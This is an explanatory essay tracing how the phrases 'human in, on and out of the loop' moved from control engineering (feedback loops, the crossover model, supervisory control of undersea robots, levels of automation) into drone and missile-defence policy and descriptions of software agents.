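# In, on and out of the loop: how the terms moved from control engineering and weapons policy to software agents

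## Feedback loops and what it first meant for a person to be in one

A company that lets a software agent pay its invoices may promise "a human in the loop", meaning an employee must approve each payment before the agent makes it. A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task.

People who build, buy or regulate such systems use three phrases for the human part. With a human *in* the loop, the system acts only after a person commands or approves the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With the human *out of* the loop, no person takes part in the action. The LIMSWiki reference page *Human in the loop* gives roughly these senses for weapons. Civilian usage is looser. State Library Victoria's glossary entry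 *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)* includes people who approve an AI system's outputs, people who only check them, and people who decide when the system should stop. In the weapons sense, that last group would be *on* the loop.

None of these definitions specifies the loop. It might be the agent's repeated cycle of picking an action and reading the result, the company's payment procedure, or something larger. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, calls all three phrases deeply ambiguous unless the speaker has defined which loop is meant. The engineers who first put people in loops avoided this problem because their loops were paths they could trace on a diagram.

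### Goal, measurement, error, correction

A room thermostat set to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal. A thermometer supplies a measurement, say 18 degrees, and the gap of 2 degrees is the error. The thermostat responds by switching on the heater, which is the correction. As the air warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 degrees the heater goes off. Engineers call this a closed loop, or feedback loop, because the path runs from thermometer to switch to heater to air and back to the thermometer. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, Cornelius Drebbel (1572–1633) built an early regulator in which a thermometer filled with alcohol or another liquid worked a valve on a furnace flue, with screws for changing the goal.

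A heater on a timer gets no feedback about the room's temperature, so it runs from six until eight even if somebody has left a window open. Engineers call this open-loop control. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering up to 1945, uses a rowing boat to illustrate the difference feedback makes. The coxswain watches the course and shouts corrections to the crew. A phonograph that played the same orders at set times might also keep the boat on course, but it could not adjust the orders if the wind picked up.

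A human in the loop originally meant a person who carries the feedback signal. For example, a pilot wants to fly due east, a heading of 90 degrees, but the compass reads 85. The pilot sees the 5-degree error and presses the rudder pedal, the aircraft starts to turn, and the compass reading changes. The pilot sees the new reading and eases off. The loop is the same as the thermostat's, except that the part from the compass face to the rudder pedal runs through a person. If the pilot looks away, the compass keeps measuring but the signal no longer reaches the rudder, and the loop is open.

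When a feedback loop becomes unstable, delay is usually the cause. If the pilot reacts several seconds late, the aircraft reaches 90 degrees while the pilot is still pressing the pedal to correct an error that no longer exists. The aircraft swings past, perhaps to 95, and the pilot corrects that error late too. If the corrections are strong enough, each swing is wider than the last, so correcting more strongly can make the problem worse. Engineers encountered instability early on in steam engines. A steam engine's governor has two balls that spin outward as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. Bissell describes how friction in the mechanism could set the engine's speed "hunting", up and down without settling. In 1840 George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, showed mathematically that a feedback device for keeping a telescope on a star could also become unstable.

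### The operator as part of the circuit

The idea of describing a skilled person's reactions and building a machine to reproduce them is older than the mathematics for doing it. Between 1907 and 1914 the American inventor Elmer Sperry patented gyroscopic steering gear for ships. An experienced helmsman turns the wheel back before the ship reaches its new course, to avoid overshooting. Bissell reports that Sperry added a part, the "anticipator", to reproduce that habit.

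In 1930, two British researchers, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, argued that a mathematical treatment of piloted flight was almost impossible, because a pilot who followed certain laws in one machine would not necessarily follow them in the next. McRuer and Krendel quote that remark in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (1974), a survey for AGARD, NATO's advisory group on aerospace research. They thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody yet had a general theory of feedback.

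The Second World War supplied the theory and the need. Anti-aircraft gunnery was a feedback problem that involved many people. Bissell writes that a typical manually controlled system needed up to 14 operators to find the aircraft, measure its range, predict its position and aim the guns. In England, the electrical engineer Arnold Tustin tested the men who aimed a power-driven gun to see whether their hand movements bore a roughly fixed, linear relation to the aiming error. If they did, engineers could calculate the behaviour of gun and gunner together with the equations they already used for automatic machinery. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, a review of the field, names Tustin's 1947 paper as the earliest study of this kind. Tustin accepted that people are not linear, but hoped that one law would account for most of the hand's movement despite its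 jerks and haphazard fluctuations.

American military laboratories had begun similar work independently during the war, and afterwards the Navy and Air Force paid for studies of pilots. McRuer and Krendel compiled the results in *Dynamic Response Of Human Operators* (1957). By the end of the 1960s the approach was textbook material. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a tutorial written for NASA, surveys "man as an element in a control system", with steering a car and turning a spacecraft by hand as examples.

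### The crossover model

A set of experiments in the AGARD survey shows what it meant to model a person as an element. A professional instructor pilot sat at a cathode-ray screen that displayed only the error, the gap between where a moving target was and where the controlled machine was. The pilot held a stiff little stick between thumb and forefinger and tried to keep the error at zero. An analog computer played the part of the machine, so the experimenters could change how it responded to the stick and see how the pilot's behaviour changed with it. (For the simplest machine they used data from another person, a relatively untrained non-pilot.)

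| Effect of holding the stick over | What the operator's hand did | Operator's delay |
|---|---|---|
| The machine moves to a new position and stays there | Added up the error over time | 0.18 s |
| The machine moves at a steady speed | Copied the error, scaled up or down | 0.14 s |
| The machine moves faster and faster | Followed the speed at which the error was changing | 0.43 s |

Crowley and Skan were right, then, that the operator changes laws from machine to machine. But McRuer and Krendel noticed that the changes cancel out. When the machine did no smoothing, the person smoothed. When the machine was sluggish in the extreme, the person looked ahead, and paid for it with a longer delay. Person and machine taken *together* behaved in nearly the same way each time, and it is the pair that the crossover model describes:

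pilot and machine together ≈ w·exp(−js·T) / (js)

Here s is the frequency of a back-and-forth swing in the error, in radians per second (2π radians make one full cycle), j is the square root of −1, which engineers use to keep track of timing, and T is the pilot's effective delay in seconds. For a swing of any frequency, the expression gives how large the correction is relative to the error and how late it comes. The relative size is w/s. It is greater than one for slow swings, which the loop smooths out, and less than one for fast swings, which the loop barely affects. It equals one when s equals w, so w is called the crossover frequency. A pilot who reacts more strongly to the same error has a higher w.

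The correction is late for two reasons. The factor 1/(js) describes a combination in which the hand sets a speed rather than a position, which always puts the response a quarter of a cycle behind. The factor exp(−js·T) adds the pilot's delay of T seconds. If a full cycle of the swing lasts exactly 4T, that delay is another quarter of a cycle, so the correction comes back half a cycle late and pushes the aircraft left just when it needs a push to the right. If the correction is also as large as the error, as it is at the crossover frequency, the swing continues forever. For the loop to settle, the crossover frequency w must be lower than the frequency of this swing, which means that w·T must stay below π/2.

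The fastest cycle such a loop can correct therefore has a period of about 4T, where T is the delay. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, that period is 1 second, and any disturbance that comes and goes faster is over before the pilot's response can help. With a delay of 60 seconds, the period is 4 minutes. Both figures are best cases, because a loop tuned to the limit never stops oscillating.

A usable loop keeps some distance from the limit, which engineers express as the phase margin, π/2 − w·T. With a reaction delay T of 0.25 seconds and a crossover frequency w of 3 radians per second, the margin is 1.57 − 0.75 = 0.82 radians, or about 47 degrees. A cycle at that frequency lasts about 2.1 seconds, twice the theoretical minimum. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so 47 degrees takes about 0.27 seconds, which is how much extra delay the loop can take. If something slowed the pilot's reactions from 0.25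 to 0.52 seconds, and the pilot went on correcting just as hard, the aircraft would start to swing and keep swinging.

Measured values fall in the same region. For a machine whose speed follows the stick, McRuer and Krendel give a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds, which leaves a margin of about 41 degrees. For a machine whose acceleration follows the stick, the figures are 3.25 and 0.33, and the margin drops to roughly 29 degrees. The second machine is harder to fly, and the pilot has to work closer to instability.

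Reacting gently keeps the loop stable but makes it less accurate. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb, the "1/3 law", that the average squared error, as a fraction of the average squared movement of the target, is about one third of (b/w)², where b is the highest frequency in the target's movement. With b = 1 and w = 3, the typical error is about 19 percent of the typical movement. Doubling w to 6 would halve the error. But with a delay of 0.25 seconds, w·T would then be 1.5, just under the limit of 1.57, and a slight lapse would tip the loop into oscillation.

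There is also a point past which trying harder makes things worse. When the target's movement gets too fast for the loop, McRuer and Krendel report, pilots begin to react *less* strongly, and the mathematics backs them up. Above a certain input frequency every increase in the strength of the correction increases the error, and on the error alone the best response would be to let go of the stick. (The pilot of a real aircraft cannot, as somebody still has to keep it flying.)

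McRuer and Krendel themselves call the model neither appropriate nor accurate at frequencies far from the crossover. Their operators were well trained and motivated, gave the task their full attention and worked in undisturbed surroundings, so the figures are close to the best a human can do. Gaines is more sceptical. The method splits the operator's output into a part that the linear law accounts for and a leftover, the "remnant". In experiments by the engineer Hall, the remnant was small only for machines that responded fairly quickly and did not wobble much. With a slow, wobbly machine, Hall's pilots began throwing the stick from one stop to the other. Gaines also warns that a fixed nonlinear device will *appear* to adapt to its task when measured this way. The warning is fair for apparent changes in strength, but it seems less damaging to the table above, because there the operators changed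 from adding up the error to following its speed, and the change was visible in the raw recordings.

The result for a minute-long delay comes from applying the same formula far outside the range these experimenters measured, and the formula describes continuous steering. An employee who approves or refuses payments makes separate decisions, perhaps between two meetings, so w does not apply. But in either case, if a process goes wrong and then rights itself or finishes before a person can notice and respond, that person is not correcting it, whatever the diagram shows.

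### Pedelty's review for NASA, 1965

By the mid-1960s the phrase "human in the loop" had appeared in a report on artificial intelligence. NASA had asked M. J. Pedelty of the American University in Washington whether the young field had anything to offer the space programme. Pedelty's *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (1965) begins by sorting control systems into those with a human in the loop and closed-loop systems "without a human in the loop", whose goals stay more or less constant. Pedelty neither defines the phrase nor puts it in quotation marks, so control engineers were probably already using it routinely. It is unclear who coined it. Engineers also wrote "man in the loop", and McRuer and Krendel used "pilot-in-the-loop".

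Pedelty then tells the history of automatic control as a gradual takeover of human functions, always by the same three steps:

1. Get a system working with a human in the loop.
2. Work out what the human does to control it.
3. Design machinery that does the same.

If the copy is precise and reliable enough, "the human may then be removed from the system". Otherwise the human stays, but the work is less tedious and leaves more attention for other things.

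Pedelty's example is the autopilot, which keeps the aircraft steady and can perhaps follow a radio beam, freeing the pilot for navigation and planning. In 1965 the pilot was still essential for seeing and avoiding other aircraft, bad weather and obstacles. Pedelty says engineers typically divide work into routine and non-routine tasks, give the routine ones to the machine, and move the boundary between them as sensors improve. A pilot who sets the autopilot's heading and monitors it no longer carries the signal from compass to rudder. Engineers later called this role supervisory control.

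The second step was the hard one, because controllers of the day needed a detailed specification of every variable and every relation between them, and it was difficult to find out exactly what a pilot was doing. Pedelty hoped for a learning machine that would receive everything the human operator sensed, observe what the operator did next, and be rewarded for predicting it, but thought it naive to expect a loosely organised "black box" to do this from scratch. The crossover model can be seen as a contribution to this second step, because it provides a description of the human controller precise enough to use in calculations.

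Pedelty justified the person's place in the loop by the machine's limits: the human supplied "judgment, decision-making and adaptation" because nobody could yet build equipment that did. The recommendations include a heading on replacing the human in the control loop, and they present this as an engineering goal that needs more research money. Responsibility, consent and the right to refuse do not come up, as one would expect in a report about steering and sampling equipment. In weapons policy and much writing on AI agents, by contrast, people ask for a human in the loop even where the machine performs well, and sometimes *because* it performs well enough to act alone. Pedelty's reason is still in use, though. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, gives a present-day definition in which the person supplies judgment or correction "that the system cannot reliably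 generate on its own", which implies that a more reliable system needs fewer people.

McRuer and Krendel insist that the pilot is an active and knowledgeable component who decides what counts as good performance and is "in every sense" in control. They also note that this work strains the pilot, demands concentration, and leaves less capacity for the unexpected. Pedelty was concerned about pilots who have too little to do. An astronaut who has let the machines fly for months may have to pilot the re-entry, so Pedelty calls for research on how human performance decays "with lack of practice".

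Pedelty's 1965 report discusses systems that gather and analyse data as well as control systems, and it also divides these into those in which a person makes the final decision and those meant eventually to be completely autonomous. A system in which the machine does the analysis and a person makes the decision is very close to what companies now mean when they promise a human in the loop. Pedelty called these "man-machine systems" and kept "in the loop" for control.

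### The office loop

In everyday speech, somebody who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" wants to know what is going on. The entry *in the loop* in *The American Heritage Idioms Dictionary* (2002) dates this use and its opposite, "out of the loop", to the 1970s, and explains the loop as a circle of people among whom information or responsibility circulates. Wiktionary's entry *out of the loop* quotes a *New York Times* story of 16 September 1976 about a former aide to President Nixon: "I was out of the loop". Green's Dictionary of Slang, under *loop*, quotes William Safire, the columnist on language, who listed the expression as a White House favourite for people privileged enough to get copies of memoranda.

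The office use of "loop" could have come from engineering, since Pedelty's report is eleven years older than the *Times* story, but the dates alone prove little. Political Dictionary's *out of the loop* gives three accounts of the idiom's origin: aircraft controls, military command and control, and the electrical circuit, which was Safire's view. All three are technical, but none comes with a document showing how the word moved from technical to office use. The closest evidence is a line that Green's Dictionary of Slang quotes from an Atlanta newspaper, about something that no one can stop: "in computer language, people are out of the 'loop,' or the decision making process". At least one journalist took the word for a technical term and used it for people who had lost the power to intervene.

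The idiom, though, is mostly about receiving information. A pilot in a control loop reads the compass and moves the rudder in response, and without that response there is no loop. The White House staff on Safire's copy list had only to read the memoranda they were sent. A software agent keeps its owner in the loop in this sense if it emails a list of the day's payments every evening, after the money has been sent.

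## Undersea robots and supervisory control

Pedelty expected machines to take over the operator's work one function at a time. In the 1970s, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out a different arrangement for undersea robots, in which the machine has its own feedback loop and a person supervises it. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes a shift in emphasis across the field at about that time. From roughly 1955 to 1970, engineers modelled closed loops with the operator inside them, as in the crossover model. They then turned to computers that help the operator make decisions and carry them out.

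*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applies supervisory control to vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. The MIT group wanted such machines because divers were close to the greatest depth they could reach, and death rates among commercial divers in the North Sea were alarming. Machines built for one fixed job could not replace divers, because many undersea jobs are different each time. Nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do an unfamiliar job by itself.

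### Moving the loop to the sea floor

A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, because seawater absorbs radio waves. If the vehicle is 1.5 kilometres away, the operator sees where it was a second ago, and a command takes another second to arrive. By the crossover model's rule, a loop with a two-second delay cannot correct anything that comes and goes in less than about eight seconds, even before adding the operator's reaction time. A sound channel also carries so little data that the video arrives as a series of stills.

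Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed one remedy that keeps the person steering, a "predictor" display that overlays a forecast of the vehicle's movement on the slow video or sonar picture. In simulations, people using it kept good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

Supervisory control instead moves the fast control loop onto the device. The MIT group defined it as a scheme in which a device with sensors, motors and a computer can make decisions and control itself for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally operates it directly or reprograms it. Signals between ship and sea floor are still delayed, but the device can make fast corrections without waiting for them.

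T. L. Brooks, who was writing a thesis at the same laboratory, was building a system of this kind for a mechanical arm and called it SUPERMAN. The operator moves a control arm by hand and a working arm copies the movement. To write a program, the operator puts the working arm where it should go, presses a button to record the position, and adds commands from a panel of other buttons. A program for taking a nut off a bolt goes like this:

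1. Put the hand of the arm on the nut and grip it with a set force.
2. Make a half-turn.
3. Pull back a set distance.
4. If the pull meets more than a set resistance, the nut is still on the bolt, so go back, let go and start again.
5. Otherwise the nut is free, and the program ends.

This is a closed loop, like a thermostat's. The resistance is the measurement, a free nut is the goal, and another half-turn is the correction. The loop does not pass through a person. The operator could join this program to another that drops the nut in a box and run both by pressing one button.

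*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists five things the supervisor does, drawn from Sheridan's later work. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the outcome, usually in that order. With SUPERMAN, the operator would decide which nut to remove, record the positions, watch the arm work, stop it if it slipped, and perhaps set a firmer grip for the next nut.

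The operator could press a stop button or take over by pulling on the control arm. But by then the working arm had moved, while the control arm was still where the operator had left it. Brooks gave the computer a separate state, TAKEOVER, to deal with this mismatch before manual control resumed. Similarly, somebody who has not been steering can have an outdated idea of what the machine is doing, which is harder to fix with a program.

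The MIT group, like Pedelty, expected computers to replace some of the operator's functions. But it predicted that this would put greater demands on the functions that remained, increasing the need for good communication between person and computer.

### The ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for a scale that runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the person. The levels below follow the version printed by Chen and colleagues, which is adapted from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The last column applies the definitions of in, on and out of the loop now common in weapons policy and software.

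| Level | What the computer does | Where the person would be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
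| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | On the loop, if there is still time to stop or override it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Unclear |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | Out of the loop, or close to it |
| 10 | Makes every decision and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The scale did not originally have these labels. The abstract of the 1978 report refers to degrees of automation and to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems", but uses none of the three phrases. Some researchers who use the scale would not sort it this way. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), the psychologist Christopher Wickens writes of greater and lesser degrees of automation *within* "human-in-the-loop systems", and measures the degree partly by Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In that usage,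 a system well above level 5 can still have a human in the loop.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If an employee is on holiday and misses a message about an invoice, a level 5 system leaves the invoice unpaid and a level 6 system pays it. At level 6, the veto period must also be long enough for the person to use it. If the submersible is 1.5 kilometres away and waits two seconds after announcing an action, the announcement takes a second to reach the ship and the veto takes a second to get back. That leaves the operator no time to think, so a system that is nominally at level 6 gives the operator no more control than one at level 7.

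There is some evidence that the difference also matters for performance. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which one person looked for targets with several simulated remote vehicles. People did better when the automation needed their consent than when they did everything by hand or when the automation acted unless they objected. The experiment covered one kind of task in a simulator, so it does not establish that requiring consent is generally the best level of automation.

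The lower levels all count as "in the loop", but they differ in how much the person sees. At level 2 the person can see every alternative, while at level 3 the computer has already discarded most of them, and the person may never learn what they were. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem by separating four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer might collect and interpret all the images from a vehicle by itself but wait for approval before acting. The person would then approve every action based on information that the computer selected.

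### Loops inside loops

The scale describes one decision at a time, but a remote vehicle has several loops running at once. Porat and colleagues use a model by Cummings and colleagues that depicts drone control as three nested loops.

The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable. The next loop out is navigation, which keeps the aircraft on its route, on schedule and away from threats. The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera, and covers decisions about what the flight is for. Health checks on the aircraft span all three loops.

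If a gust tips the drone while its operator is deciding which road to film, the autopilot levels the wings within a fraction of a second, and the operator may not notice. The operator is out of the flight-control loop but in the mission loop. If the operator then sends the drone to another road, the navigation software works out the route, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow it. An outer loop sets the goal for the loop inside it, as SUPERMAN's operator did for the nut program.

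So "there is a human in the loop" can be true of the mission but false of the flight control. *Principles into Practice* criticizes this ambiguity. Naming the loop removes it but doesn't settle which loop matters. The innermost loop matters for keeping the aircraft in the air, and a human there would probably be a liability on a link with a long delay. Whether the drone should be filming that road at all is decided in the outermost loop.

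Staying out of the inner loops also lets one person handle several aircraft, because manual flying takes so much attention. Porat and colleagues worked with experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. In their first study, an operator checked five drones by comparing 13 readings for each with a paper list. Each drone took about five minutes, so a fault that appeared just after a check could go unnoticed for most of the 25 minutes needed to check all five. With better displays and a moderate amount of automation, an operator could supervise up to 15 drones. The limit was three for managing missions and cameras, although both jobs might be called "human oversight".

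### "Out of the loop" as a state of the operator

If a computer closes the inner loop, the operator is out of that loop by design. Researchers wanted to know how this affects the operator, who is still expected to notice when the computer goes wrong. Micalizzi's master's thesis, *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (1981), has a section headed "In the loop vs. out of the loop". Micalizzi writes that the question had occupied researchers for two decades, and describes people in the loop as exercising active control and people out of the loop as "passive monitors". A passive monitor is still watching the screen, a position that many people would now call *on* the loop.

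Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, compared the two positions. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen students worked with a screen on which a cursor followed a moving target while random disturbances pushed the cursor off course. Some students steered the cursor with a stick. Others watched an autopilot steer it in imitation of a human operator, with a reaction delay and a little random error.

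About five times in each 150-second run, the cursor's response to the stick changed. Before the change, the stick set a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration, but afterwards it set almost only the acceleration, which makes steering much harder. The students had to pull a trigger when they noticed the change, and they earned extra money for good detection. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. Another group did the reverse, and a control group watched for all six days.

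The students who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. Chance alone would produce differences as large as each of these less than once in a hundred such experiments. Kessel and Wickens attribute them partly to touch. Watchers rely only on their eyes, while people who steer also feel their hand start to move differently as the machine changes. People who steer can also test a suspicion by pushing the stick.

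The results after the groups switched roles are more relevant to supervisory control. Students who had steered first were better at watching than students who started out as watchers. Those who had watched first had only a slight advantage at steering on the first day, and it was gone by the second. The control group got no measurable benefit from its first three days of practice. Watching an autopilot therefore taught students little about flying or watching.

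The failures in this experiment occurred about every 30 seconds, and the participants expected them and had money at stake, so boredom can hardly explain the result. Boredom would be an additional problem with real automation, which may run for months without a fault. But the experiment tested a small group of male students on one tracking task, and other tasks have given the opposite result. Micalizzi reports a simulated landing in poor visibility, by Ephrath and Curry, in which pilots detected slow failures faster in the axis they were monitoring than in the axis they were controlling by hand. Curry and Ephrath's explanation was that a monitor does better when steering takes up a lot of attention, when the person at the controls adapts slowly, or when random noise hides the signs of failure. Consistent with this, when Kessel and Wickens gave the students a second task to do with the other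 hand, detection worsened more among those who were steering than among those who were monitoring.

The finding about practice is a problem for the classic approach to automation described in "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), in which designers automate what they can and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. If skill comes mainly from controlling, an operator who spends the normal hours watching is poorly prepared for the abnormal ones. Pedelty had the same worry about astronauts.

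By the 1990s, "out of the loop" described more than whether an operator's hands were on the controls. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* cites Endsley and Kiris (1995) on "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", a loss of situation awareness and manual skill that can cause trouble when the automation breaks down and the operator has to take over. Situation awareness is the psychologist Mica Endsley's term for knowing what is going on, and it has three levels. For example, a pilot who is low on fuel has to see the gauge, understand that the reading is too low for the distance left, and project when the engines will stop. Endsley and Kiris use "out of the loop" for somebody who no longer knows what is going on, even if that person has every right to intervene.

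In 1997, Kaber and Endsley went further and classified supervisory control and monitoring as forms of out-of-the-loop performance, according to *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency. They listed four consequences: operators miss changes and fail to intervene, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the system, and get out of practice at controlling it by hand. Under their classification, Sheridan's supervisor, who plans the work and can stop it at any moment, is out of the loop, although a policy document would describe the same person as in the loop or on it.

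Two further experiments suggest that people who have the authority to intervene may not use it. Gawron describes a study by Riley in which pilots could choose whether to let a computer do part of a simple task. When the computer began to fail, a third of them kept using it throughout the failure. Chen and colleagues report a study by Manzey and colleagues in which an automated aid helped people diagnose faults in a simulated system. The aid improved performance overall, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it. Those who had worked with the most automation also did worse when they had to return to manual control. Manzey and colleagues recommended a medium level of automation wherever people need to maintain their manual skills.

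A supervisor does not always know less when the machine does more. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people had higher situation awareness and less work when the computer took over the choice between options. Performance was worse when person and computer drew up the list of options together than when either did it alone. Perhaps making a choice can take attention away from the situation, though the result may be specific to that task.

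Wickens, who had run the steering experiment with Kessel, argues in Hancock and colleagues that the trade-off is far from inevitable. A 2010 review by Wickens and colleagues found that adding automation to improve routine performance did not necessarily make people worse at coping when it failed. Wickens suggests clear displays and training in how the automation works, including practice with unexpected failures. In one experiment with a remotely supervised rover, sounds and visual cues about what the automation was doing reduced the operators' loss of awareness without changing their supervisory role or giving them more authority.

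## The US Air Force plan of 2009 and the phrase "on the loop"

The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a strategy for military drones, has a shorter name for the position of the undersea robot's supervisor, "man on the loop". One of the plan's ten assumptions is that robust command and control makes "supervisory control" of drones possible, and the phrase appears in brackets to explain that term.

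The phrase appears again in section 4.6 of the plan, "Path to Autonomy". The section starts from the OODA loop, a model of fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Air Force expected computers to go from supporting people in each step to taking a full part in it, and to complete the whole cycle in microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. People would monitor how machines carry out certain decisions: "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'".

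A person in the OODA loop takes part in a decision. A commander who reads a report and orders a strike is in it, even though no signal passes through the commander to an aircraft's rudder. McRuer and Krendel's pilots were in a different kind of loop, in which they carried a signal from a screen to a stick.

### Boyd's cycle and the value of speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, wanted to explain why American fighter pilots got the better of Soviet-built jets in the Korean War. Marra and McNeil, in *Understanding "the Loop"* (2013), a law review article on regulating drones, summarize Boyd's answer. The advantage in a dogfight lay with the pilot who made faster and more accurate decisions, and who could throw the opponent's cycle out of step. (They name the aircraft as the F-18 and the "MiG-5", neither of which fought in Korea. The jets were the F-86 and the MiG-15.)

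A pilot observes an enemy jet turning left, orients by working out that it is trying to get behind the pilot, decides to turn more tightly, and acts by moving the stick. This changes the situation, so the pilot observes again. If one pilot needs three seconds for this and the other needs four, the faster pilot has started a new manoeuvre by the time the slower one acts, and the slower pilot is responding to a situation that no longer exists. The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which Marra and McNeil quote, describes an advantage that "increases with each cycle".

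Delay does similar damage in a control loop, but engineers measure it against the machine and the disturbances the machine has to cope with. If a loop is fast enough for the job, they can stop speeding it up, and if it is not, they can design around the delay, as the MIT group did. In Boyd's model, each side measures its speed against the enemy's cycle. A three-second cycle is fast if the enemy takes four seconds but slow if the enemy takes two. Each side's improvement therefore gives the other a reason to speed up, and the model has no point at which either side is fast enough to stop.

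The U.S. Air Force plan recommends drones for missions limited by human physiology, such as by the speed of human reactions. It says that drones that perceive and act with little human input would "greatly shorten decision time", which it considers critical because adversaries were automating too. In Sheridan and Verplank's work, the delay had come from the link to the sea floor rather than from the operator.

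Besides speed, the Air Force wanted one pilot to be able to direct many aircraft. In the near term, it expected multi-aircraft control with a "man in the loop" to cut the number of operators needed for flights to and from the mission area by up to 40 percent. A pilot directing a whole swarm cannot steer each drone, even when the enemy is slow.

The plan's case for speed has weaknesses. Boyd's pilot had to be accurate as well as fast, and the plan says much less about accuracy. It compares future drones to a chess master who outplays merely proficient players, but a master would also beat them in a slow game. The figure of microseconds can only apply to the computing. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second moves a quarter of a millimetre in a microsecond, so there would be hardly anything new to observe before the next cycle. The same passage that puts people "on the loop" also says the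 loop will move toward becoming a "perceive and act" *vector*, which has no return path and so is not a loop.

### What the person on the loop could still do

Under the 2009 plan, political and military leaders would first have to decide whether machines should make lethal decisions at all, under what circumstances, and who would be responsible for mistakes. Machines would not be given that authority just because they were technically capable of using it. The plan called for this discussion to happen soon, so that it would guide the technology.

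If the answer was yes, commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase of a mission, just as they set rules of engagement for their personnel. Trust would grow in steps. People would monitor operations and could override a drone or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously during the mission".

That last promise is hard to reconcile with a cycle of microseconds. Many of the satellites in the plan are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, so the operator sees an event a quarter of a second late, and an override takes just as long to arrive. A practised reaction adds another quarter of a second, which brings the total to about three-quarters of a second. In that time, a machine with a one-microsecond cycle would complete some 700,000 cycles. Judging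 whether a strike is lawful takes much longer than a practised reaction.

A person could still call off the rest of a mission, or divert a missile that takes half a minute to arrive. The override works only on operations that last long enough for someone to intervene, which is a narrower power than overriding a decision. It also needs a working link, and the *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* acknowledges in its pages on communications that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" of one.

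### "Man in the loop" before 2009

The engineers' sense of the phrase remained in use for guided weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *GBU-15 Guided Bomb Unit*, a fact sheet on a glide bomb that entered service in 1983, lists a "man-in-the-loop link". A sensor in the bomb's nose sends pictures to an aircraft, where an operator steers the bomb by remote control. The feedback signal passes through the operator, as it did through the pilot with the compass.

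The same bomb has a mode in which the pilot locks it onto a target before release and then leaves while it steers itself. To a control engineer, nobody is in the loop after release. In today's weapons policy there would be a human in the loop, because a person chose the target. (The fact sheet dates from after 2001, so it is evidence that the older sense lasted, and no help with when it began.)

In missile defence, "man in the loop" already meant the person who gives the order to fire. The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", was a US programme of the 1980s to develop a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles. The best time to hit a missile was the boost phase, when it was rising slowly with a bright exhaust flame and all its warheads still on board. In 1984 a Pentagon official, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I*, said that such a defence would have to be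 active within two to three minutes of launch, and that somebody had "better make sure it isn't a friendly launch".

The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, from January 1988, gives a tighter official timeline for interceptor rockets based in space.

| Time after Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | US sensors register the attack |
| 58 seconds | The interceptors have to launch |
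| About 3 minutes at the earliest | The interceptors reach their targets |
| 5 minutes at most | The boost phase ends |

The commander would have 28 seconds to decide. Critics had long argued that only a computer could respond in time, and Congress addressed this concern in December 1987. Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support command systems that would let a defence fire on missiles in the boost phase, or the phase just after it, "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Congressional aides nicknamed the provision "PTL", for "people that launch".

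General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, wrote to a senator that the rule did not conflict with its plans. He estimated that a decision 40 to 100 seconds after launch would reduce the defence's performance only slightly. That is 10 to 70 seconds after the first detection.

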